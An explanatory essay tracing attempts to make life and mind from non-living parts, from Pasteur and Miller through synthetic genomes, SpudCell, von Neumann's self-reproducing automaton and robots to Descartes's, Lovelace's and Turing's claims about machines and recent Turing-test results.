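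Biologists now know that a sperm starts development by causing a release of calcium inside the egg. Salt solutions can cause the same release, as can pricking a frog egg with a needle. The sperm also brings the father's genes, but the egg can start developing without them. Loeb's eggs were already living cells that lacked only the signal to start, so newspapers were wrong to report that he had come close to creating life. Loeb did think creating life was worth attempting, and wrote in 1912 that biologists must either make living matter or find out why they cannot.

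Living things do not readily arise from non-living matter. In the early 1860s Pasteur boiled broth in flasks with long, bent necks, which let in air but trapped dust. The broth stayed clear for months. When he tipped a flask so that the liquid touched the dust in the neck, microbes soon grew in it. He concluded that the microbes in spoiled broth come from other microbes. Canned food keeps for years because heating kills the microbes in it and the seal keeps others out.

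Pasteur's opponents had some evidence on their side, because broth made from hay sometimes turned cloudy even after boiling. In the 1870s Ferdinand Cohn and John Tyndall explained that hay carries bacterial spores that survive boiling, so the cloudy broth had never been sterile. Pasteur's conclusion has therefore held under the conditions he tested, which were sterile broth, modern air and a wait of months or years. His experiments cannot rule out that life began from non-living matter on a lifeless planet over hundreds of millions of years.

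### Miller's sparks

In 1953 Stanley Miller, a student of the chemist Harold Urey at the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce some of the chemistry of the early Earth. He filled a closed glass loop with water, methane, ammonia and hydrogen, because Urey thought the early atmosphere had contained those gases. He boiled the water in a flask, and the steam carried the gases past an electric spark, which stood in for lightning. A condenser then cooled the mixture, and the condensed water carried whatever had formed back into the flask.

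After a week the water was deep red. Miller found glycine and alanine in it, two of the amino acids that make up proteins, and weaker signs of others. When researchers reanalysed the dried residues from his experiments in 2008, they found more than twenty amino acids. His experiments also produced urea, the compound Wöhler had made.

Wöhler and Kolbe had chosen each reaction themselves, so someone could have argued that the chemist's intelligence had taken the place of the vital force. Miller chose the gases and the spark, but he did not guide the reactions that followed, and amino acids formed anyway. However, many geochemists now think that the early atmosphere was mostly carbon dioxide and nitrogen, and sparks make far fewer amino acids in those gases. Miller had also made only a few of the smallest parts of a living thing, and was still very far from making a whole one.

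### Synthetic genomes

In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States announced a bacterium with a chemically made genome, or complete DNA sequence. They started with a computer record of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats. They added some coded text as a watermark and ordered more than a thousand short pieces of the sequence from a company that synthesizes DNA. They joined the pieces in stages, mostly inside yeast cells, into a genome of about 1.08 million base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, and transferred it into cells of a related species. The cells controlled by the new genome became *M. mycoides* and multiplied. An earlier version of the genome had failed because one letter was missing from an essential gene.

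The experiment refuted the idea that DNA must come from a living thing to work. It did not produce a cell from non-living matter, because yeast had assembled the genome and a living bacterium had supplied the membrane and all the machinery that reads DNA. As the new cells divided, they gradually replaced those parts with their own, but they could not have started without the originals.

The institute's researchers next removed as many genes as they could. In 2016 they reported a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any natural organism that biologists can grow on its own in a laboratory. They did not know the function of 149 of those genes, nearly a third of the total. The cells also had irregular shapes, and a later team restored nearly normal shapes by putting 19 genes back.

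### SpudCell

The other way to make a cell is to start with separate molecules and combine them until they behave like one. On 1 July 2026 a team led by Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart at the University of Minnesota announced that it had made a cell this way, which it calls SpudCell. The university's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes it as built entirely from non-living chemical components. The team posted its paper, *A Chemically Defined Synthetic Cell Capable of Growth and Replication*, on the preprint server bioRxiv the next day.

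SpudCell is a liposome, a tiny drop of water inside a fatty membrane. It contains DNA, a commercial kit of 36 enzymes for reading DNA and making proteins, and the raw materials they work on. Its genome has about 90,000 base pairs, against 4.6 million in the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and is split across seven circles of DNA called plasmids. According to the university, biologists had estimated the smallest possible genome for a living cell at 113,000 base pairs. SpudCell's genome is smaller because it lacks genes that a living cell needs.

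Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* explains how the parts work together:

1. **Feeding.** The researchers add other liposomes filled with sugar, lipids, enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. SpudCell's DNA contains the instructions for a membrane protein that attracts these feeder liposomes.
2. **Growth.** When a feeder liposome touches the cell, the two membranes fuse and the supplies spill inside.
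3. **Copying DNA.** Enzymes copy the plasmids, using a system that the laboratories of Hannes Mutschler and Christophe Danelon pioneered.
4. **Division.** Natural cells divide with the help of a cytoskeleton, an internal network of protein fibres. SpudCell has none. Proteins crowd together on its membrane instead and bend it until the cell splits in two.

Each round takes about 12 hours at 30 °C, according to Hunt's *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch* for CNN, while *E. coli* can divide every 30 minutes. Other groups had already made membranes that divide and had copied DNA inside artificial cells. According to the physicist Tom Robinson in Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*, nobody had previously linked the two so that the cell's own DNA controls growth and division. Robinson did not work on SpudCell, but he has since joined Biotic, the nonprofit that Adamala and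 others founded to develop it.

### Why SpudCell stops after five generations

SpudCells go through about five generations before they falter. In Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, Engelhart said that the supplied ribosomes deteriorate. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford who was not involved, suggested that each division may also dilute them. Nobody yet knows which problem matters more.

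The cells also lose DNA. A SpudCell needs at least one copy of each of its seven plasmids, but it has no cytoskeleton to share them out. After five generations only about 30% of the cells had the full set. A simple calculation shows how chance alone could produce a loss of this size. Suppose that a cell has five copies of each plasmid when it divides, and that each copy is equally likely to end up in either daughter. The chance that a given daughter gets no copy of a given plasmid is

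(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

The chance that it gets at least one copy of all seven is

(31/32)⁷ ≈ 80%,

and the chance that a line of cells keeps all seven through five divisions is

0.80⁵ ≈ 33%.

The five copies are an illustrative assumption, and the real number may be different. At the same rate, only about one cell in nine would still have the full genome after ten divisions, which is why small errors in sharing out DNA matter so much.

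### Whether SpudCell is alive

Adamala does not think SpudCell is alive, and neither do most of the scientists whom reporters asked. Their main reason is that it cannot sustain itself. It cannot make ribosomes or process food for energy, and it has no good way to remove waste. Drew Endy of Stanford, a co-founder of Biotic who did not work on the experiment, told Hunt that Adamala had constructed a cell but had not created life. He pointed out that it can divide only if researchers feed it everything, including ribosomes. Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life and supervised Adamala's doctorate, told Quanta Magazine that the cell's inability to make its own ribosomes limits its capacity to grow and keep reproducing.

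The second reason is that SpudCell does not evolve. The team genetically altered some cells to produce more of the protein that fuses with feeder liposomes. Those cells grew faster and had more offspring, and after five generations they had outcompeted the original type. Their advantage was larger when food was scarce. This is selection, but evolution also needs new variations to arise, and here the researchers had introduced the variation themselves. The enzyme that copies SpudCell's DNA makes too few errors to supply useful mutations. Adamala wants to replace it with a less accurate one, though too many errors would ruin the genome.

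The bioengineer Yuval Elani of Imperial College London noted that some of SpudCell's lifelike behaviour comes from mechanisms quite unlike those of natural cells, and he did not regard this as a flaw. Condorcet had made the same allowance for Vaucanson's duck, but SpudCell deserves it more because it really does copy its DNA and divide.

Other specialists were more critical. In Live Science's *Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab*, the biophysicist Cees Dekker of Delft University of Technology said the paper left him with substantial technical questions about how robust the findings were. He thought the publicity should have waited for peer review. Some scientists suspected that the team had timed the announcement to promote Biotic, which launched at the same time. Adamala did not object to the charge, saying she wanted more attention and money for the field.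 Spektrum's *Künstliches Leben* also reported displeasure among specialists.

The journal *Cell* had already rejected the paper. According to Infobae's *Científicos de Estados Unidos crean la primera célula de laboratorio* (2026), the objection was that the work was not real biology. Bucci (2026), in *SpudCell, il lavoro che ha ridefinito la biologia sintetica*, attributes this objection to one of the reviewers and compares it to criticising a flight simulator for not being a bird. That comparison undersells SpudCell, because a flight simulator does not fly. Adamala's comparison with the Wright brothers' first aeroplane is closer. In mid-July 2026 Science News reported that the manuscript had yet to undergo peer review, so the figures above rest on the team's own account. The team has released its data and methods, which should allow other laboratories to check the figures.

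### What nobody has made yet

Nobody has built a self-sustaining cell without parts from living things. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) set the goal of a chemical system that can replicate and evolve when fed only small molecules. SpudCell falls well short of this. Its ribosomes and enzymes are not themselves alive, but the ribosomes come from *E. coli*, and the enzymes in kits like the one it uses come from bacteria that manufacturers grow for the purpose.

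Adamala said in the University of Minnesota announcement that her cell proves that growth and replication need no "mysterious magical spark". An experiment from 1968 is good evidence against an objection that a modern *Naturphilosoph* could raise, that the cell's ribosomes supplied the spark. Peter Traub and Masayasu Nomura separated the smaller half of an *E. coli* ribosome into its RNA and proteins, mixed them again in a test tube, and found that they reassembled into a working part. A ribosome's ability to make proteins therefore seems to depend on how its molecules fit together.

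Ribosomes are still extremely hard to make. A bacterial ribosome has more than 50 proteins as well as its RNA, and in bacteria about a third of all ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes. Science News reports that nobody has yet made a working ribosome from scratch. Adamala's team is trying to have ribosomes built from genetic instructions. A SpudCell that could do this would need far less help, but it would still need a way to produce its own energy and to share out its DNA reliably.

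A cell of that kind would show that people can make a living thing from non-living matter, but not how life first arose. SpudCell's enzymes and ribosomes are products of billions of years of evolution, and the first cells must have relied on much simpler molecules. Scientists do not agree on what those molecules were or how they came together. Chemists have made amino acids and some of the building blocks of RNA under conditions that may have existed on the early Earth, though they have often had to purify the products of one step before starting the next. Nobody has begun with simple gases and minerals, left them alone, and ended with something that copies itself and evolves.

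## Whether a machine can build a copy of itself

In the seventeenth century, reproduction was an easy way to tell an animal from a machine. René Descartes had argued that animals are machines. In a 1683 letter, the French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle objected that a male and a female dog-machine placed side by side will eventually produce a third little machine, but two watches placed side by side will never produce another.

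In a similar story, Queen Christina of Sweden tells Descartes that she has never seen her watch give birth to baby watches. *Animals and Machines*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, calls the story probably apocryphal. It traces the story back only to a 1924 text by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, more than 270 years after Descartes died.

Fontenelle was right that watches do not reproduce, but he gave no reason to think that other machines couldn't. In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley imagined a watch that contained a mould, lathes and files for making another watch. He argued that the first watch would still need a designer, but he did not dismiss the idea as absurd.

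### Plans that must contain themselves

There is also a logical argument that no machine could copy itself. A machine that builds a copy of itself needs plans that show all its parts, including the plans themselves. The plans must therefore contain a drawing of the plans, which must contain a drawing of that drawing, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a related argument in a 1948 lecture, which he published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of it, as well as the equipment for carrying the description out. A parent would then have to be more complicated than its offspring, and each generation would be simpler than the last. Living things do not get simpler in this way, so von Neumann tried to find out where the argument went wrong.

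### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir where large numbers of simple parts float about. He thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. The machine has three units:

- A, the constructor, builds whatever machine its instructions describe.
- B, the copier, makes a copy of any instructions it receives.
- C, the controller, switches the other two on and off in the right order.

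He called these three units together D. He then added a set of instructions that describes D, also made of floating parts, and inserted it into a slot in A. The complete machine reproduces in three steps:

1. C switches on A, which follows the instructions and builds a second D. The slot for instructions in the new D is empty.
2. C switches on B, which copies the instructions.
3. C puts the copy into the empty slot and releases the new machine.

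The new machine consists of D and the instructions for D, exactly like its parent.

The regress stops because the machine uses the same instructions in two ways. A carries them out, and B copies them. The instructions describe A, B, C and an empty slot, but they do not have to describe themselves, because B can copy them without interpreting them, just as a photocopier can copy a page in any language.

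Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, restates the scheme in symbols. If d(X) is the description of a machine X, then

(A, d(X)) → X

(B, d(X)) → d(X)

(D, d(X)) → (X, d(X)).

X can be any machine that the system can describe, including D itself. Putting D in place of X gives

(D, d(D)) → (D, d(D)).

The original machine remains, so there are now two. Neither A nor B could do this alone. If A receives its own description, it builds another A, but the new A has no description, so it cannot build a third. B can copy descriptions but not build machines.

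The scheme also answers the argument that offspring must be simpler than their parents. A can build something more complicated than itself because the extra complexity comes from the instructions. If the instructions describe both D and another machine, F, the parent builds a copy of itself and an F. If an accident then changes the description of F, the machine can still reproduce, but it makes a different by-product, and its offspring inherit the change. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity, which he did not specify, can build only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves or build more complicated ones.

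### A program that prints its own text

A short computer program can avoid the regress in the same way. Suppose a programmer tries to make a program print its own text by quoting it. In Python, `print('hello')` prints *hello*, which is nine characters shorter than the program. A longer quotation does not help, because the program is always at least nine characters longer than the text it quotes.

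This program succeeds:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The first part stores the sixteen characters between the quotation marks under the name `s`. The second part, `print(s%s)`, uses `s` twice. Python treats the first `s` as a pattern to follow and inserts the second `s` into it. In the pattern, `%r` means "insert the text here, in quotation marks", and `%%` means "print one percent sign". Python prints everything else in the pattern unchanged:

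| Piece of the pattern | What Python prints |
|---|---|
| `s=` | `s=` |
| `%r` | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` |
| `;print(s` | `;print(s` |
| `%%` | `%` |
| `s)` | `s)` |

The pieces in the right-hand column join to form the whole program. The pattern contains the mark `%r` in place of a copy of itself, much as von Neumann's instructions describe a machine with an empty slot.

The program is still much less than a self-reproducing machine, because it does not make another computer or another copy of Python. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) raises this point about self-copying programs in general. They copy only a description of the organism, not the means of producing it, because the surrounding system does the construction.

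### What von Neumann anticipated about cells

Biologists later found that cells also use their instructions in two ways. Before a cell divides, enzymes copy its DNA regardless of what the sequence means. Other molecules use stretches of the DNA as instructions for building proteins, including the enzymes that copy the DNA. Von Neumann gave his lecture five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, and more than a decade before biologists worked out the genetic code.

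Von Neumann compared his instructions to a gene and his copier's work to the duplication of genetic material. He saw that random changes to the instructions would resemble mutations, which are usually lethal but sometimes produce offspring with new traits. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had suggested in 1944 that chromosomes contain both the plan of an organism and the means of carrying it out. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's correction that chromosomes contain only a description of those means. Part of Brenner's interview for Web of Stories is titled "Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right".

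DNA has two matching strands, and each can serve as a template for a new partner. Watson and Crick worked this out from X-ray photographs and chemical evidence. Von Neumann did not predict this chemistry, and nothing in his theory implied it.

He also warned that the comparison with genes was imperfect. His instructions describe the offspring completely, but he thought a natural gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues". This was a good guess about bodies, since no stretch of DNA describes the shape of a hand. Genes do, however, specify the sequences of proteins exactly.

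Cells also differ from von Neumann's machine in how they reproduce. The machine builds a complete new machine beside itself, but a cell grows and splits, so each daughter cell inherits working equipment as well as DNA, as Driesch's separated embryo cells did. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a version of von Neumann's model that carries two sets of instructions, one to follow and one to copy, and notes that two sets are not logically necessary. A bacterium can use a single DNA molecule for both purposes.

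### The simulated automaton

Von Neumann worked out his design in detail only for a much simpler world, an endless grid of squares called a cellular automaton. Each square is in one of 29 states, and at every step it changes according to its own state and the states of its neighbours. A machine in this world is a pattern of squares. After von Neumann died in 1957, Arthur Burks completed the design and published it in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

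The machine and its instructions take up about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, the first computer version did not appear until 1995, and it used a simplified design. The automaton needs no fuel and cannot repair damage.

It is easy to make a pattern multiply on a grid if the rules do the copying. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli began computer experiments at Princeton with numbers that reproduced. In his simplest scheme, which he had first tried by hand on graph paper, the rules copied a 5 to the square five places away. Barricelli found such numbers disappointing because they could mutate but would never become anything more complex than numbers. He then changed the rules so that numbers needed others nearby to reproduce, and groups of numbers began to multiply together.

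Doubrovinski proposes a test to distinguish an object that reproduces itself from one that its surroundings copy. A self-reproducer must have a code and a machine. Its offspring must inherit any change an experimenter makes to the code, but not changes to the machine, because the offspring's machine is built afresh from the code. Removing the machine must also stop the code from being copied. Doubrovinski proves that a pattern that merely spreads from square to square fails the test, and has shown that von Neumann's automaton passes only on certain assumptions.

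### Copies from prepared parts

Builders of physical machines face a similar problem, because they can make reproduction easy by using parts that already perform complicated functions. Von Neumann warned that anyone who gives the parts too many such functions will "lose the problem at the moment of defining it".

In 1957 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose described wooden blocks that could copy the way they were linked. There were two kinds, A and B, which could hook together as AB or BA. When he shook loose blocks in a narrow channel, they collided without linking. When he started with one linked AB pair in the channel, the blocks that hit it tilted into position and formed more AB pairs. A BA pair produced only BA pairs. Each starting pair therefore passed on which of the two arrangements it had. Penrose supplied the energy by shaking the channel. His later models copied longer chains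 by a method he based on DNA.

The chemist Homer Jacobson used a model railway to demonstrate self-reproduction. His "organism" was a pair of cars on a siding, one carrying instructions and the other able to detect passing cars and switch the points. The pair diverted one car of each kind from the main track to the next siding, where they formed a second pair. Every car of the first kind already carried the instructions, so the system did not copy them.

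A recent robot does something similar without a track. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built modules, each made of two triangular segments with motors, magnets, a battery and a small computer. Five modules form a robot they call a seal. A parent seal picked up five loose modules one at a time. The new modules folded into a second seal, and the two robots twisted apart. A simpler three-module robot also made a copy of itself.

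A person steered the parent to each loose module and judged by eye whether it had attached. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body shape, and they have not tested whether the offspring can reproduce. The robots assemble finished modules but do not make them. Still, the experiment improves on most earlier electromechanical systems, which they say worked only in simulation or in carefully structured surroundings.

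Xenobots, tiny swimming clusters of frog cells, have produced several generations. According to TRT World's *No cause for concern*, researchers reported in 2021 that these clusters gather hundreds of loose cells into piles, which become new xenobots within a few days. A computer search found that a parent shaped like Pac-Man produced more generations. But the loose cells were already alive, and the researchers had to supply them.

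### Reproduction from raw materials

No one has yet built a machine that reproduces itself from raw materials. The mathematician Edward Moore proposed one in 1956, which he called an artificial living plant. It would take materials from air, water and soil, refine them using energy from sunlight, make them into parts and assemble the parts into a copy of itself. Moore thought the project might take five to ten years and cost $50–70 million, but allowed that it could take several decades and cost hundreds of millions.

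Von Neumann had dealt with the logic, so Moore expected the hardest problems to be in chemical engineering. A self-reproducing machine has to make every part it needs, including the parts of its tools. In 2008 the RepRap project, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer had started at the University of Bath, made a 3D printer that could print the plastic parts for another printer. People still had to buy the motors, circuit boards and metal rods and assemble the machine. The small computers in Zhang and colleagues' Columbia University robots are even harder to make, because their chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars.

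SpudCell does not meet Moore's standard either, because it needs ready-made ribosomes and enzymes. Many bacteria do meet it, growing and dividing in little more than water, sugar and mineral salts. If mechanism is true, they are self-reproducing machines, though nobody designed them. The world's factories, mines and power stations also make more of themselves from ore, oil and sand, but only with millions of people working in them.

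## The claim that machines cannot converse, reason or originate

Descartes thought that animals were machines but people were not. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined machines that looked like human beings and copied their actions as closely as possible, and he gave two tests that would still distinguish them from people. Many later claims about the limits of machines are versions of one of these tests.

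### Descartes's two tests

The first test is conversation. Descartes accepted that a machine could utter words, even in response to what someone did to it. It might ask what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cry out that you were hurting it when you touched another. But he could not conceive of a machine that arranged words in different ways to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can.

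The second test is range, because Descartes was sure that a machine that did some things as well as a person, or better, would fail at others, and that these failures would show that it did not act from understanding. He called reason a "universal instrument" because it serves on every kind of occasion, whereas the parts of a machine need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that it was "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life as our reason makes us act. In the philosophy of his time, that phrase meant impossible for all practical purposes, though not strictly impossible.

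A little arithmetic shows why he thought so. Someone who knows 1,000 words can string ten of them together in 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, ways. If only one string in a trillion makes sense, that leaves 10¹⁸ sentences. A machine with a separate part for answering each sentence would weigh a billion tonnes, even if each part weighed only a milligram.

But a machine does not need a separate part for each situation. In 1642, five years after the *Discourse*, Blaise Pascal began work on a mechanical calculator. Five of its number wheels are enough to enter any of ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers for addition, so no pair needs its own wheel. Descartes could fairly have answered that the wheels could do only one task, addition. That answer held until 1936, when Turing showed that one machine can carry out any computation if it receives suitable instructions. He did not show that anyone could find the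 instructions for holding a conversation.

### La Mettrie's talking ape

The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie thought that Descartes should have treated humans as machines too. In *Man a Machine* (1747), he praised Descartes for proving that animals are pure machines, and claimed that Descartes had added a separate human soul only as a trick to get theologians to accept the rest. La Mettrie gave no evidence that Descartes was insincere.

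La Mettrie argued mainly that people acquire language by training. The Swiss physician Johann Conrad Amman had taught deaf pupils to speak, read and write, and La Mettrie wanted to send him an ape. He had little doubt that it could learn to pronounce words and, through them, a language. If animals are machines and an ape can learn to talk, then a machine can learn to talk. He added that Vaucanson had needed more skill to make his flute player than his duck. A mechanical man that could talk would take still more skill, he wrote, but was "no longer to be regarded as impossible".

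La Mettrie was wrong to think that an ape could be taught to speak. The American psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home from 1947, and after years of lessons she could say about four words. Other chimpanzees have learned many hand signs, though researchers dispute whether any of them makes sentences. La Mettrie also admitted that he did not know how matter comes to feel or think, so he had no design for a talking machine. He had shown only that Descartes had not ruled one out. But his guess that speech comes from training describes today's language models better than anything Descartes wrote about machines.

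### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace made the best-known claim that machines lack originality. In 1843 she published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed, and which was to take its instructions from punched cards. In her *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and could follow mathematical analysis, but could not anticipate any new truth.

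When Turing (1950) quoted the remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he dropped the word "whatever" and, more importantly, the warning just before the remark. Lovelace had told readers to beware of exaggerated ideas about the engine, and had said that people who first overrate a new thing tend to undervalue it once they are disappointed. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on misleading language about computers, therefore treats the passage as a caution. Turing called the remark an objection to thinking machines, though he agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that it did not rule out a future machine that learns.

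Most of what Lovelace wrote elsewhere in the notes fits the milder reading. She suggested that the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could use. She expected it to produce numbers that nobody knew, because its users would need to know only the sequence of operations, not the answer. Her example was the Moon's motion, for which astronomers had published about 295 coefficients, though their calculations agreed exactly on only about a third. She thought that only building and using the engine could settle to everyone's satisfaction whether it could follow analysis in its whole extent.

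However, Lovelace went beyond warning about hype when she denied that the engine could discover a truth nobody had told it how to reach. Turing replied that the engine was a universal computer. With enough storage and speed, it could have run any program, including one that learns, so its design did not impose the limit she described. Lovelace had no reason to foresee such programs, and Turing thought the point had probably not occurred to Babbage either.

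In 1887 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made the broader claim that every reasoning machine lacks originality and initiative and "cannot find its own problems". He did not count this as a fault, since people want a machine to do their business and not its own.

### Jefferson's sonnet

By 1949 Manchester had a working electronic computer, and newspapers were calling such machines brains. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon at the university, objected in his Lister Oration that June. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. Fine sonnets produced by shuffling symbols would not satisfy him. Turing told a reporter that a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine.

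Turing replied that Jefferson's standard would make it impossible to know that anyone else thinks, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts. In practice, he wrote, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested questioning a machine poet about its work, as teachers question pupils to find out whether they have learned something parrot fashion. In his imagined example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. If a machine could keep answering like this, Turing did not think Jefferson would dismiss it as an easy contrivance.

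Language models can now write a sonnet and answer questions of this kind about it, which meets the observable part of Jefferson's demand. The part about felt emotion is a claim about inner nature, and Turing did not refute it. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but thought his own question could be answered without solving that mystery.

### What Turing said about all the other things machines would never do

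Turing collected many claims of the form "you will never be able to make [a machine] to do X". The examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

People seldom gave reasons for these claims, and Turing thought that most of them came from unconscious generalisation. A person sees thousands of machines, each ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. English children reason in the same way when they decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing traced many of the limits to small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, few machines could store even a thousand digits, and a machine that can store very little cannot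 behave in many different ways.

Turing's explanation fits Descartes well, because the machines he knew were clocks, mills and the moving figures in royal fountains. It fits Jefferson less well, because he knew about the Manchester computer and more storage would not have answered his objection. Turing allowed for this, noting that many claims about what machines cannot do are disguised versions of the argument from consciousness.

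Machines have since done several things on the list. Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned from experience in the 1950s. Language models use words properly most of the time, and they also make many mistakes, which is on the list too. Enjoying strawberries and falling in love require feelings, so a machine's behaviour could not settle whether it does either. Another item, making someone fall in love with the machine, requires feelings only in that person, and some chatbot users say they have fallen in love with one.

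Turing's first answer on originality, that machines often surprised him, is weak. He admitted that the surprises came largely from his own hasty calculations, and a roulette wheel also surprises people. His better argument was that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone who writes a machine's rules may have no idea what they will lead to. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones.

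Turing also proposed getting more out of a machine than its makers put in by building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with signals that acted as rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, so he thought it would be strange to say that the machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. He had tried this once, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

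In October 1949 Turing and Jefferson both took part in a discussion in the university's philosophy seminar. According to the notes, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the mathematician Max Newman answered an argument from Gödel's theorem and then said that logic could not settle the matter. He said the case against machines rested on a belief that they cannot do anything radically new, which people would have to investigate by experiment.

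### Five minutes of conversation

Turing's experiment was a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and it does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's famous figures come from a separate forecast, not from this criterion. He expected that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

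Turing's forecast was too early. At the 2000 contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test, judges correctly identified the machines about 91% of the time after five minutes. Turing also greatly underestimated the storage needed. He expected it to be half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which he thought sixty programmers could fill by hand in fifty years. Llama 3.1, one of the first language models to do well in the test, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the space he expected. But he had also said that a quicker method than hand programming seemed desirable, and teaching the machine turned out to be that method.

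Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the experiment with two groups, students at their university in San Diego and people recruited online. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Some models received instructions to play a shy young person who used slang and knew about internet culture, while others received only basic instructions. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions by fixed rules, served as a baseline.

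| System | Instructions | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 in character scored significantly higher, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people. Llama in character was about as convincing as the real people.

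ELIZA's score is a reason for caution. Interrogators who chatted with it were right 77% of the time, only seven points above the level in Turing's forecast, though nobody thinks ELIZA comes close to understanding English. Turing's threshold is easy to approach when the interrogators are untrained and have only five minutes. He may have sensed this, since he said in a 1952 BBC discussion that a machine would need at least another hundred years to succeed with no questions barred.

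Other critics object that the test rewards deception. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a simple program won the first Loebner contest, in 1991, partly by imitating human typing errors, and that a machine has to conceal any ability that people lack. Turing anticipated this and expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. *Can machines think efficiently?* (Winchell, 2025) gives a modern example, in which an interrogator asks for the position of one pixel of a certain colour in a large image within five seconds, a task only a machine could manage. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) answers that complaints about trickery come largely from a later reinterpretation of the test by Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, and that a close reading of Turing's paper does not support them. That is a fair defence of Turing, but actual contests still depend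 heavily on concealment.

The result of a Turing test also depends on what the judges believe machines can do. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model passed the test in Finnish, partly because it was fluent but also because it did things the judges believed no language model could do. Judges who knew more about current models might have decided differently.

A related criticism was itself an impossibility claim. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) lists Robert French among those who argued that the test detects human habits instead of general ability. In 1990 French held that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He suggested asking how good "Flugly" would be as a glamorous film star's name, because people answer from a lifetime of associations that he thought nobody could program. He did not consider that a machine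 might pick up such associations from vast amounts of human writing. The San Diego results count against his claim, though few interrogators in five-minute chats ask questions as searching as his.

Descartes's first test requires a machine to answer sensibly whatever anyone says to it, but not to pass for human. GPT-4.5 with basic instructions lost most of its games because it did not sound like a person, yet it could reply aptly to nearly any remark. ELIZA fools some people but fails Descartes's test, since it cannot say how many legs two horses have. Hundreds of millions of people now ask language models questions that nobody prepared them for. The answers are usually relevant even when they are false, and Descartes did not require them to be true. His claim about conversation is therefore refuted, and so is his reason for it. Llama has 405 billion numbers, far fewer than the 10¹⁸ sentences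 in the earlier calculation, so it cannot have a separate part for each sentence.

### Poems, stories and pictures

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the present, with poems that ChatGPT had written in the style of each. They used the first poems ChatGPT produced rather than selecting the best. More than 1,600 people, most of whom seldom read poetry, tried to tell the two kinds apart and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group rated the machine's poems higher on most qualities, unless the researchers told them that a machine had written the poems. Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were simpler, and that people who found the human poems hard to follow took this as a sign that a machine had written them.

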